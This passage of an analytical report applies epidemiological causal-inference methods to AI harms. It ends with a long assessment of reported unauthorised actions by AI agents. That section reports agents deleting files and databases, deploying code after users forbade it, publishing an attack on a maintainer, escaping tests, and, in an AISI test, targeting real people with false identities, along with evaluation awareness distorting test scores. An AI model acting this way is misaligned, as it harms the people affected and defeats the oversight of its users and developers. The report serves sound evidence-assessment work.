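Even here, the mileage is the weaker part of the rate. An industry association publishes total miles, but its figures stopped in May 2025. To extend them, the researchers estimated that Waymo, the largest operator, had driven about 170 million miles in total by the end of 2025, and divided that by Waymo's share of the industry. They estimated that share by averaging Waymo's shares of the industry's miles (about 49%) and crash reports (68%).

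Using a share of crashes to estimate miles assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's, which a crash rate should help to test. The rate falls from 9.4 crashes per million miles whichever figure is used. The 2025 rate is about 4.4 with the 49% figure alone and about 7.5 with the 68% figure alone, so the fall could be anywhere from a fifth to just over a half.

The crash rate for a whole industry can fall even if no company's cars become safer. Suppose company A has 5 crashes per million miles and company B has 20. If each drives 10 million miles, their combined rate is 12.5. The next year A drives 90 million miles and B still drives 10 million. The combined rate falls to 6.5, although neither company has improved. To rule this out, an analyst would need crashes and miles for each company, preferably separated by city and type of road.

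These figures also don't show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis would subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips. That requires a human crash rate for similar roads and the same kinds of crash. People often settle minor scrapes without telling the police, so police records leave out many of the small collisions that a self-driving car company may have to report. Comparing police totals directly with company totals would make self-driving cars look more dangerous than they are.

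## Weighing rival explanations

Measuring a change in a rate accurately doesn't show what caused it. The crash rate of self-driving cars may have fallen because the software improved, or because the safest company drove a larger share of the miles. To support a causal claim without a randomised trial, an analyst has to work out what each rival explanation predicts and check it against the data. Epidemiologists did this when studying the harms of smoking, because they couldn't randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years.

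### How smoking became an accepted cause of lung cancer

Recorded lung cancer rose steeply in the early twentieth century, about 15-fold in some British figures. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, people first blamed better diagnosis or car exhaust. Better diagnosis would put more cases on record, and analysts now raise the same objection about AI incident counts.

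In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, after adjustment for many other factors. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a hidden gene might make people both smoke and develop cancer. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes how Jerome Cornfield and colleagues responded in 1959 by asking how strong such a gene would have to be. If smoking had no effect on lung cancer, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it too. Even 90% would be enough only if nobody without the gene got lung cancer.

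*Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) reviews the evidence that a US government committee used in 1964. The committee had 24 case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people with and without a disease, and seven cohort studies, which follow smokers and non-smokers over time. All of them linked smoking to lung cancer. In the cohort studies, smokers died of it at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. Almost every study with adequate data found that the risk varied with how much people smoked and for how long. The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, even though researchers had failed to cause lung tumours in animals with tobacco smoke, except possibly in dogs.

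The first report did not conclude that smoking caused cancers of the oesophagus and bladder, for which smokers' odds of the disease were only 2.4 and 2.3 times those of non-smokers. A second report in 1982 drew that conclusion for oesophageal cancer, as the ratio had risen to 3.1 by then, but not for bladder cancer. Neither report made a causal claim for a ratio below 3. Later research clearly linked smoking to both cancers, so this caution delayed two correct conclusions.

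Associations in AI research are often much smaller. In the US survey by Perlis and colleagues, daily AI users were 1.24 times as likely as other people to have at least moderate symptoms of depression. A real effect can produce a ratio that small, but so can a weak confounder.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

*The environment and disease* (Hill, 1965) sets out nine viewpoints for examining an association before calling it causal. The ratings in the last column of this table are judgements about AI data and do not come from Hill.

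| Viewpoint | Question | How well it carries over to AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Well for rates, badly for raw incident counts |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Only if their data and methods really differ |
| Specificity | Is this exposure linked to this harm and little else? | Badly, since fraud and depression have many causes |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Well with usage logs, badly with a single survey |
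| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Partly, because distress can also increase use |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Well for software failures, less well for effects on people's minds |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else is known? | Partly, since little is known yet |
| Experiment | Does the harm fall when somebody removes the cause? | Very well for models, less well for people |
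| Analogy | Do similar things cause similar harms? | Badly, since both sides can usually find an analogy |

Hill did not mean his viewpoints as a checklist. Phillips and Goodman complain in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* (2004) that people cite his paper almost entirely for its "criteria", although he said that no set of rules can settle a question of cause and effect. His own test was whether there is "any other way of explaining the set of facts before us" (quoted by Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, 2020). Adding up the viewpoints makes no sense, because a claim that satisfies eight of them is still wrong if the harm came before the exposure.

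AI researchers' biggest advantage over Doll and Hill is that they can run experiments. They can run the same model on the same task a hundred times, then change one instruction and repeat the runs. Nobody can do this with smokers. The comparison provides causal evidence about the model's behaviour in that test. It doesn't establish whether the same change would protect users, though a company can get some evidence of that by switching a feature off and tracking complaints.

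A gradient can appear without a causal effect. If lonelier people spend more hours with chatbots and are also more depressed, depression will rise with hours of use even if the chatbots do nothing. Shimonovich and colleagues think people generally overrate gradients as evidence of causation. The absence of a gradient can also mislead, because some harms need only one exposure. A criminal who gets working malware from a model on the first try doesn't become more dangerous by making more requests.

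Incident reports may rise after a company releases a new model, but journalists also write more about AI in those weeks, so the timing fits both an increase in incidents and an increase in reporting.

Phillips and Goodman also repeat Hill's warning against relying too heavily on significance tests, since systematic error is often larger than random error. The warning is especially relevant to usage logs. An analysis of ten million conversations has almost no random error, so even a difference that comes entirely from who chose to use the product will be statistically significant.

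### How strong would a confounder have to be?

The E-value turns Cornfield's question into a number. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is:

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

Suppose users of an AI product suffer some harm twice as often as non-users. The E-value is 2 + √2, or 3.41. If the product is in fact harmless, an unmeasured confounder could explain the whole gap by being 3.41 times as common among users and making the harm 3.41 times as likely. If one of these associations is weaker, the other has to be stronger. The formula comes from an inequality that holds when the exposure has no effect:

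RR ≤ ab / (a + b − 1)

a is how many times as common the confounder is among users, and b is how many times as likely it makes the harm. To fully explain a risk ratio of 2, a confounder with a = 2.5 needs a b of at least 6, and both numbers must always exceed 2. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends the E-value for research on AI incident databases but states that both a and b must reach it. As the example shows, only the larger one must.

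| Comparison | Risk ratio | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Depression in daily AI users and others (Perlis and colleagues, unadjusted) | 1.24 | 1.8 |
| Depression in daily chatbot users and others (the hypothetical town) | 1.61 | 2.6 |
| Lung cancer in smokers and non-smokers (US data from 1958) | 10.73 | 20.9 |

In the hypothetical town from the first section, a history of depression was 3.1 times as common among daily chatbot users and made current depression six times as likely. Both figures exceed the E-value of 2.6, and the history explained the entire gap. Nobody has found a comparable confounder for smoking, where even the lower end of the 95% interval (a ratio of 8.02) gives an E-value of 15.5.

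Critics point out that the E-value only rescales the risk ratio and adds no new data. *A First Course in Causal Inference* accepts this in part, but defends the number because it has a concrete meaning. An analyst still has to judge whether a confounder that strong is likely. One way is to treat a measured factor, such as age or income, as if it were unmeasured, and calculate how strongly it is associated with both AI use and the harm. If measured factors easily reach 1.8, an unmeasured one might too. This comparison has no known formal justification, according to the textbook, so it is a rough guide. The E-value also depends on what the researchers had already adjusted for, which makes it a poor way to rank studies against each other.

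A more serious problem for incident data is that the E-value covers only confounding. It assumes that the study recorded harms equally well in both groups and that nothing distorted who got into the data. Suppose two chatbots each harm one user in 10,000, but journalists report 6% of the cases involving the famous one and 2% of the cases involving the other. The recorded rate for the famous chatbot will be three times as high, which gives an E-value of 5.4. The difference in reporting explains the whole gap, but an analyst might conclude from the E-value that only a very powerful confounder could explain it.

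### Bounds for unreported incidents

If nobody knows what happened in the missing cases, an analyst can calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about them. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and Srivastava and Sah propose it for incident databases.

Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 companies whether an AI agent caused them a financial loss last year. Only 600 reply, and 30 of them say yes. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) If none of the other 400 had such a loss, the true share is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If all of them did, it is 430 in 1,000, or 43%. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the answers are missing, and asking more companies won't narrow it unless a larger share of them reply.

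A range that wide is accurate but not very useful. The regulator can narrow it by adding an explicit assumption. Among companies that replied, 5% had a loss. If companies that stayed silent were at most three times as likely to have had one, no more than 60 of the 400 silent companies did, and the range narrows to between 3% and 9%. Readers who think the silent companies were even more likely to have had a loss can substitute their own figure.

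Analysts can tell which of two products has the higher rate of harm without knowing how many harms go unreported, as long as reporting isn't far more complete for one product than for the other. Suppose a database records 30 harms per million sessions for product A and 10 for product B, and analysts think that between 5% and 20% of harms get reported. The true rate is then 150 to 600 for A and 50 to 200 for B. These ranges overlap, so B could be the more dangerous product. But if the two reporting rates differ by no more than a factor of two, A's true rate is between 1.5 and 6 times B's.

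### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause should have no effect. If an association appears there anyway, something else is producing it and may also be producing the main result.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* gives an example from flu vaccination. Studies had found that older people who got the vaccine were much less likely to be hospitalized with pneumonia or flu, or to die, in the following season. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues checked the weeks before flu began to spread, when the vaccine could hardly have protected anyone, and found an even larger difference. The likely explanation is that healthier people were more inclined to get vaccinated.

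Suppose reports of cloned-voice fraud rise by 60% in the year after a company releases a voice-cloning tool. Reports of forged paper cheques are a possible negative control, because the tool doesn't help anyone forge a cheque, but a campaign encouraging victims to report fraud would raise both. If cheque fraud reports rise by 50% in the same year, the increase specific to cloned-voice fraud is only about 7% (1.6/1.5 ≈ 1.07). The analyst should also consider whether criminals have switched from cheque fraud to voice cloning, which would lower cheque fraud and make the tool's effect look too large.

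A negative control must share the bias the analyst is worried about. Cornfield and colleagues reported that smoking had almost no association with car accidents. That is evidence against the suspicion that smokers are generally unlucky or reckless, but it does little to answer Fisher's objection that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, because such a gene would probably not cause car accidents.

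Researchers can also replace the exposure instead of the outcome. Studies of smoking in pregnancy compare the mother's smoking with the father's, because both reflect the family's circumstances but the mother's should affect the baby more. A study of companion chatbots could similarly compare chatbot use with use of an AI tool that nobody talks to, such as one that sorts photographs. If daily use of the photo tool were just as strongly associated with depression, companionship would probably not be the cause.

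### GRADE and AI tests

GRADE is the most widely used method for rating how certain a body of medical evidence is. Its four levels (high, moderate, low and very low) describe how confident reviewers are that an estimated effect is close to the true one. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies starts at low. Reviewers then raise or lower the rating for the reasons below, which are illustrated with examples that don't come from GRADE.

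| Reason | Change in level | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down 1 or 2 | Graders knew which plans people had written with a model |
| Unexplained inconsistency | Down 1 or 2 | Two similar surveys find opposite associations |
| Indirectness | Down 1 or 2 | Law students stand in for lawyers |
| Imprecision | Down 1 or 2 | The interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm |
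| Publication bias | Down 1 or 2 | Developers release only their flattering results |
| Large effect | Up 1 or 2 | Users suffer the harm three times as often |
| Dose-response gradient | Up 1 | Heavier users suffer it more often |
| Confounding that should hide the effect | Up 1 | The companies that use agents most have the best security, and still have more incidents |

Shimonovich and colleagues note that a risk ratio between 2 and 5 counts as a large effect. The survey by Perlis and colleagues found a ratio of 1.24, so it gets no upgrade, and evidence of this kind stays at low certainty or below for the claim that AI use causes depression. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues starts at high certainty, but using it to judge today's models would mean taking off perhaps two levels for its very wide interval and at least one for indirectness. That would leave it at very low, and both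 ratings seem right.

GRADE works less well for tests of models. It rates estimates of an effect, so it is of little use for an existence claim, such as AISI's finding that a model completed a simulated network attack. It also has no category for a test that runs the same model with and without a safeguard. Read literally, GRADE starts such a test at low certainty because it isn't randomised, even though only the safeguard differs. Shimonovich and colleagues point out that GRADE also gives no extra credit to natural experiments.

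GRADE's upgrade for large effects is the most dangerous part to copy. In OpenAI's test of unauthorised actions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. No medical study finds a larger ratio, and GRADE would upgrade this evidence because confounding rarely produces such a gap. But if Astra recognised the test, it could score 0% however it behaves elsewhere. Reviewers of AI tests can use GRADE's five reasons for doubt, listing contamination, weak elicitation and evaluation awareness under risk of bias, and leave out its starting levels and upgrades.

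### When evidence counts twice

An analyst who has several pieces of evidence can combine them with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a rival explanation predicts the evidence equally well, the ratio is 1 and the evidence does not change the probability of the claim.

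Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst initially gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a certain companion app worsens some users' depression. Incident databases A and B then each record a rise in cases (likelihood ratio 4 each), and hospital records show that patients got worse after they started using the app (likelihood ratio 3). Multiplying the initial odds by all three likelihood ratios gives odds of 48 to 9, or 84%. That is correct only if the three pieces of evidence are independent of one another both if the claim is true and if it is false.

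| How database B relates to A | Ratio for B, given A | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sources and separate biases | 4 | 48 to 9 | 84% |
| Some shared sources | 1.5 | 18 to 9 | 67% |
| The same news stories | 1 | 12 to 9 | 57% |

Suppose database A had an 80% chance of recording a rise if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, since a media panic could also produce a rise. If B copies its cases from the same stories, B is certain to record a rise once A has, whether or not the app is harmful. The ratio for B therefore falls to 100% divided by 100%, or 1, and the analyst who multiplied by 4 for B counted the same rise twice.

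Two sources can share a bias without sharing any data. Two incident databases compiled from different newspapers will both grow during a media panic. Safety tests by ten laboratories may all find no problems because the model recognised each time that it was being tested. For this reason, reviewers using GRADE lower their rating of the evidence when studies disagree without explanation, but don't raise it when studies agree.

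Hill put more weight on "similar results reached in quite different ways" than on repeats of one design. The smoking studies are an example. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, observed that every retrospective study implicated smoking, but that there was a serious objection to their comparison groups. Another retrospective study would have been open to the same objection. A cohort study, which records people's habits before they fall ill, has other weaknesses but not that one, so it added more evidence.

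Evidence from several sources is even more convincing when their biases run in opposite directions. For example, a survey of an app's current users should understate the harm, while a news database probably overstates it. If both indicate harm, neither bias can explain both results, so someone defending the app would need a separate explanation for each.

### Proposals for an epidemiology of AI

Some researchers want to study AI the way epidemiologists study tobacco or air pollution. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from pollution research between personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot for health advice, and ambient exposure, which reaches people regardless of their choices. For example, an algorithm may decide someone's insurance claim even if that person has never used a chatbot.

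A proposed study would follow 13- to 17-year-olds with no earlier diagnosis of depression for 12 months. It would measure chatbot use from app logs and the teenagers' own reports, and record who became depressed. The researchers would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. This design would deal with reverse causation better than a single survey does, but three difficulties remain.

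One person's use of AI affects other people, but standard methods assume that each person's outcome depends only on their own exposure. In a study comparing pupils who use apps for making fake nude images with pupils who don't, most of the victims would be among the non-users, so the apps might look harmless or even protective. Researchers can avoid some of this bias by comparing whole schools, though images also travel between schools. Parikh and colleagues recommend methods that model the network of contacts between people.

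The exposure also keeps changing. Companies update their models during a study, and a chatbot adapts to each user, so two teenagers who both report "daily use" may have had different experiences. But researchers can also learn from an update. When a platform changes its safety filters on a particular date, they can compare its users before and after the change with users of a platform that changed nothing.

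Unexposed people are also getting harder to find. The American smoking data in the table above included about 109,000 non-smokers and 79,000 smokers. In a 2025 survey that Parikh and colleagues use, 57% of US adults already used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. The rest were not a fair comparison group, because AI use varied with education, which affects health in many other ways. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of graduates. Non-users also have ambient exposure to AI. Researchers may have to compare heavier with lighter users, or countries with different rules, but either comparison introduces new confounders.

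*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) avoids some of these problems by studying interactions instead of people. When a professional such as a doctor or a loan officer consults an AI system, a language model would record the exchange in eight standard fields, including the task, the recommendation, how well it fits the available evidence and the institution's policies, and whether the professional overrode it. Institutions could later check whether low scores predict bad outcomes. Because the system would record routine exchanges as well as failures, it would supply the denominator that incident databases lack.

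The proposal is still mostly a plan. In a small trial, the judging model gave the same scores when it ran twice, but it can repeat the same mistake. Tempest-Walters calls the approach analogous to epidemiology rather than a form of it, mainly because the judge is the same kind of system as the model it evaluates. If both models have the same error about a drug, the judge will approve the bad advice, and rerunning it won't reveal the error. The method also requires a body of evidence, a written policy and an accountable human reviewer, so it could cover a hospital's diagnostic assistant but not a teenager's companion chatbot.

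## A worked assessment of unauthorised actions by AI agents

The claim "AI agents increasingly act against their users' or developers' instructions" combines existence (such actions happen) with a trend (they are becoming more frequent). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending emails, with little supervision. "Increasingly" could mean that there are more cases in total, or that each use of an agent is more likely to produce one. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its systems needs to know whether the second is true.

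"Against instructions" is also ambiguous. An agent that deletes a folder after its user has forbidden it has disobeyed, but one that misreads "clear the cache" and wipes an entire drive may have been trying to obey. This assessment counts an action as unauthorised if the agent went beyond what its user or developer permitted, whatever the reason. This definition avoids guessing at motives, which are very hard to establish from a screenshot.

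### What the researchers counted

The main data on ordinary use come from the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with funding from AISI. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) introduced its method in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched the social network X for posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, include a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and contain an image or a link to a shared chat. They wanted transcripts, which record what a system did and not just what somebody said about it.

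| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model kept as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the user or developer. They call an incident "scheming-related" if it involves either covert behaviour or the pursuit of differing goals, so an agent that openly ignores an order counts, as does one that hides what it did.

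The score measures the strength of the evidence. A post that makes a claim without a transcript or screenshot gets 2 at most. A 4 means the behaviour is unusual but innocent explanations remain plausible. A 5 requires clear evidence that makes a scheming-related explanation more plausible than an innocent one, though the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor, or the source somewhat doubtful. A 7 requires evidence that would concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 requires unambiguous proof of serious, strategic and covert behaviour. The researchers instructed the model to pick the lower score when unsure and to penalise jokes, advertising, ordinary errors and behaviour that the user had deliberately provoked. They also removed incidents that the model identified as experiments.

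Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Almost three-quarters only just qualified, so an analyst should check whether the trend looks the same among the 182 that scored 6 or more.

The incident that scored 8 began when a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such a post. This is much better evidence than a single screenshot, because two people with different interests described the same event and the blog post was public.

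Merging duplicate posts substantially changed the count. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Some duplicates remain. The researchers counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, but by their own description one post was a round-up of several stories and two were later reports of incidents already listed. Three doubtful entries hardly affect a total of 698, but the researchers manually checked only groups of three or more posts, so other duplicates may have been missed.

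### How far to trust the scores

Two experts scored 52 posts by hand, and their agreement with each other was 0.70 (weighted kappa). Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, the highest of nine models. As in MIT's test, these are different comparisons, so the higher figure does not show that the model judges better than a person.

A more serious problem is that the researchers selected the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour. In the full data, only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. When real cases are this rare, even a tiny error rate can make a substantial share of the reports false. If the model wrongly passed 0.1% of the 183,420 posts, about 180 of the 895 reports rated credible would be false. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low.

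Such errors would inflate the number of incidents, but they probably did not cause the rise. The number of screened posts grew from 31,159 in the first month to 53,449 in the last. At a constant error rate of 0.1%, false reports would have grown from about 31 to 53. If we ignore duplicates, subtracting these from the monthly incident counts of 65 and 319 leaves 34 and 266, a steeper rise. Scoring errors could explain the rise only if the model had become more error-prone, perhaps because screenshots of coding agents became more common and are harder to judge.

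### From reports to a rate

Incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. The 95% interval, allowing for the uneven daily counts that the researchers measured, is roughly 3.4 to 7.0, so the increase is too large to attribute to chance.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also checked whether people were simply talking more about misbehaving AI. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold over the same period, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves about 2.9. The growth curve the researchers fitted to the daily counts rises by about 47% a month, or about 27% after adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post.

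These comparisons help to rule out the possibility that incidents rose only because discussion increased. But like the OECD's division by AI news, they correct for attention without correcting for how much people used agents. During these five months, developers released a series of models better suited to working as agents, along with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running them. If people were running 2.9 times as many agents by the end of the period, that growth would account for all of the remaining increase.

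The midpoints of the first and last months are 120 days apart, so 2.9-fold growth would mean that agent use doubled about every 78 days. To check this, an analyst would need the number of agent runs in each month, ideally from the developers' own logs. The study has no such figures, and according to the study, its method cannot provide them.

Growth in business spending on advanced AI is a rough substitute for growth in use. Trout and colleagues reported that this spending grew roughly fourfold in 2025, or about 1.6-fold in 120 days. If use grew at the same rate, unauthorised actions per use would have increased about 1.8-fold. But spending covers much more than agents, the year only partly overlaps with the study, and use of a new product can grow far faster than the market as a whole.

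| Growth in agent use | Growth in the share of cases reported | Change in unauthorised actions per use |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.6 | × 1 | × 3.1 |
| × 1.6 | × 1.7 | × 1.8 |
| × 2.9 | × 1.7 | × 1.0 |
| × 4 | × 1.7 | × 0.7 |

The first row allows for the possibility that discussion grew because more people were using agents. If so, treating all of the 1.7-fold growth as a change in reporting would correct for increased use twice. The last row fits the incident counts equally well, but it implies that agents became better behaved.

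The rate of unauthorised actions also depends on the unit of use. An agent that works for four hours has more opportunities to exceed its permissions than one that works for ten minutes. If people started giving agents longer jobs, unauthorised actions per job could double without any change in the rate per step.

### The July count

The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The "record high" is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, which found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. July may still be the highest calendar month, because those 32 days fall partly in February and partly in March, but the Observatory recorded about ten incidents a day in both periods. The near-doubling reflects a low count in June and disappears if the trend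 is measured from March.

The July figure also tests the earlier trend on new data. If reports had kept growing by 47% a month, there would have been about 1,900 in July, roughly six times the actual number. This comparison assumes that the Observatory still counts reports the same way. The slowdown does not show that agents became safer, since people may have grown used to small failures and stopped posting about them.

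Publicity is a serious rival explanation for the jump between June and July. In July, news came out that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Someone whose agent had deleted a file without permission might have ignored it in June but posted a screenshot in late July, when many people were discussing rogue agents. The Observatory's method is sensitive to publicity because, as Eastern Eye reports, it relies on people posting about incidents on X, and software developers posted most of this year's cases. Developers were probably also among the people who followed the Hugging Face story most closely.

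The Observatory's daily records could help separate the two explanations. If publicity caused the jump, the count should have risen after the news broke, and people should also have posted more cases from spring, since nothing in July could change how agents behaved in April. If a new model caused it, the increase should have started with the model's release and been concentrated among its users. Publicity about Hugging Face cannot explain the earlier rise from October to March, but previous viral stories, such as the one about the deleted emails, may have had a similar effect.

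The OECD's monitor logged a news story about the July figure as an AI incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). An analyst who cited this entry as confirmation of the Observatory's count would be counting the same evidence twice.

### What AISI's tests add

Unlike posts on X, tests provide a denominator, the total number of runs. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. In its technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison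 (2026), AISI states that the attempts failed and that, as far as it knows, no real-world harm resulted.

The rate should be calculated per run, as 10 of 122 or 8.2%, because several of the 19 actions came from the same run. The 95% Wilson interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%, but it assumes that the runs were independent. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that an agent in one run left things behind that agents in later runs found and used, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

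The average also combines very different models. Business Standard reports that seven models were tested, so five of them took no unsanctioned action. If each model had an equal share of the runs, about 17, Mythos 5 would have acted without authorisation in roughly half of its runs. The other five could still have rates of up to 16%, because 17 runs without an incident are too few to rule that out. The equal split is only an assumption, but it illustrates why 8.2% should not be treated as "the rate for AI agents".

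The conditions were also unusual. AISI gave the agents live internet access and switched off the safety classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The task was to break into a system. Few people use agents this way, so the result supports a claim about powerful models in tests of this kind but gives almost no information about an office assistant that manages a calendar.

It is also unclear whether the agents disobeyed anyone. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent concluded in its written reasoning that it was probably on the real internet. The agent still seems to have believed that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise. Targeting them was unauthorised under the definition used here, but it would be misleading to present it as defiance of an instruction, and a better-informed agent might have behaved differently.

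A single test cannot show a trend. AISI had never before seen an agent target real people in this way, but a first sighting can result from new test conditions or new behaviour. AISI has since searched around 40,000 older test transcripts, according to iTnews. Such a search is more useful for identifying a trend than any number of new disclosures, because it applies the same scrutiny to old and new models. A fair comparison would require older runs in which agents also had internet access and no classifiers.

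### Incidents that somebody investigated

AI companies have disclosed similar events. On the day AISI's report came out, OpenAI revealed two more cases of models escaping their tests, in addition to the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, notes that Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to organisations' working systems.

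These cases strengthen the existence claim, because the companies had access to the logs and little reason to invent events that embarrassed them. The companies were accused of exaggerating the dangers of their own products, but The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* points out that this accusation is harder to make against AISI, a government body.

The number of disclosures is a poor guide to the trend because companies are now looking much harder. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If they publish hundreds of new cases this autumn, many may be older events that nobody had noticed. An analyst should date each case by when it happened and compare only periods that investigators searched equally thoroughly.

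Investigations can also partly establish causes. In AISI's test, internet access was a necessary condition, since an agent without it could not have contacted anyone outside the test. The Decoder describes something similar in the companies' incidents, where models without their usual safeguards got onto the internet during security tests. It is harder to say why an agent with access deceived people. According to The Decoder, AISI explains the deception as a by-product of agents doing what they were told. That is plausible, but it rests partly on the agents' written reasoning, which does not always reflect what drove their behaviour. AISI could test the explanation by repeating the challenge many times with one change, such as an explicit list of permitted targets.

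None of this explains the increase on X. Most of those incidents involved people using ordinary products for work, with the standard safeguards on, and hardly any came from an investigation.

### The objection to anecdotes

Before the Observatory, most evidence of scheming came from staged experiments. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe several criticisms of this evidence, some of them taken from *Lessons from a chimp* by Summerfield and colleagues (2025), whose title compares the field with the search for language in apes. Critics said that researchers tended to collect striking anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses, and that some designed scenarios that encouraged bad behaviour. They also said that when a model schemes because a prompt pushed it to, the experiment shows that it can scheme, but not that it tends to do so unprompted.

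Shaffer Shane and colleagues answer that their incidents came from real work and were not staged. They add that behaviour in normal use is better evidence of a tendency, but concede that measuring that tendency would require knowing the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed and did not. They also present the incidents as a source of hypotheses for later experiments.

This answers the complaint about artificial scenarios well. The researchers are less convincing when they say that their incidents are free of the distortion caused by models recognising a test. In some of the incidents they collected, Google's Gemini wrongly concluded that an ordinary user was testing it and adjusted its answers. Collecting evidence from X instead of the laboratory also does not make it less anecdotal, because people post the interactions that surprised them, and a screenshot of an agent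 obeying a ban on deleting files would attract no attention.

The researchers also acknowledge that many of the most harmful incidents may have resulted from incompetence. Agents that deleted databases might have misunderstood their instructions or failed to foresee the consequences. This possibility would seriously weaken a claim that AI agents scheme. It matters less for a claim about unauthorised actions, because the database's owner loses the data either way. It does affect the remedy, since agents that misunderstand instructions need different fixes from agents that ignore them.

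The hypotheses may be the most valuable part of the study. For example, the researchers noticed that coding assistants often deployed code after users had forbidden it, and they suggest that these models may have acquired an implicit goal of writing and deploying code. An evaluator could give an assistant the same job several hundred times, with and without the ban, and count how often it deploys the code. That would produce a rate with a known denominator, and repeating the test on older and newer models would show whether the rate is changing.

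### The verdict

Taken through the five kinds of claim, the evidence supports the original sentence only in part.

| Kind of claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Established | AISI and the companies examined their own records, and two accounts support the matplotlib case |
| Level | Not established for ordinary use | AISI's 8.2% applies to one unusual test |
| Trend in reports | Established from October to March | The rise is too large for chance and outpaced discussion of AI |
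| Trend per use | Not established | Growth in agent use could account for all of it |
| Prediction | Failed its first check | Growth at the earlier pace would have produced six times as many reports in July |
| Cause | Established in part, for investigated events only | Investigators can trace how an agent reached its target, but not why reports rose |

The word "increasingly" is the main problem, because most readers will take it to mean that agents are becoming less obedient. "Against instructions" also has to go, since some of the best-documented agents seem to have misjudged the limits of their task. A version that the evidence supports would be:

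AI agents have taken actions that their users or developers did not authorise, both in ordinary use and in tests. Researchers found 4.9 times as many incidents of this and related behaviour reported on X in February–March 2026 as in October–November 2025. This increase does not establish that agents now exceed their authority more often per use, because agent use and people's readiness to report incidents may both have grown.

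## Stating the limits in a risk assessment

The final claim about AI agents in the last section gives a count, a period, a source and two explanations that the data can't exclude. An analyst can turn these parts into a template and reuse it. The template for causal claims in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is a good starting point, but it begins with people whom researchers assigned to use AI. A correlational claim has no assignment, so it needs a denominator in place of a control group and a list of rival explanations in place of the word "caused":

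During [period], [source] recorded [observation] out of [denominator] in [systems and setting], with [uncertainty]. [Rival explanations] could also account for this. [Result] would change the conclusion. Applying the conclusion to [other systems or settings] requires more evidence.

AISI runs the same simulated attack on one model after another, so its network works as a benchmark. The template gives this claim for the newer version of Mythos Preview:

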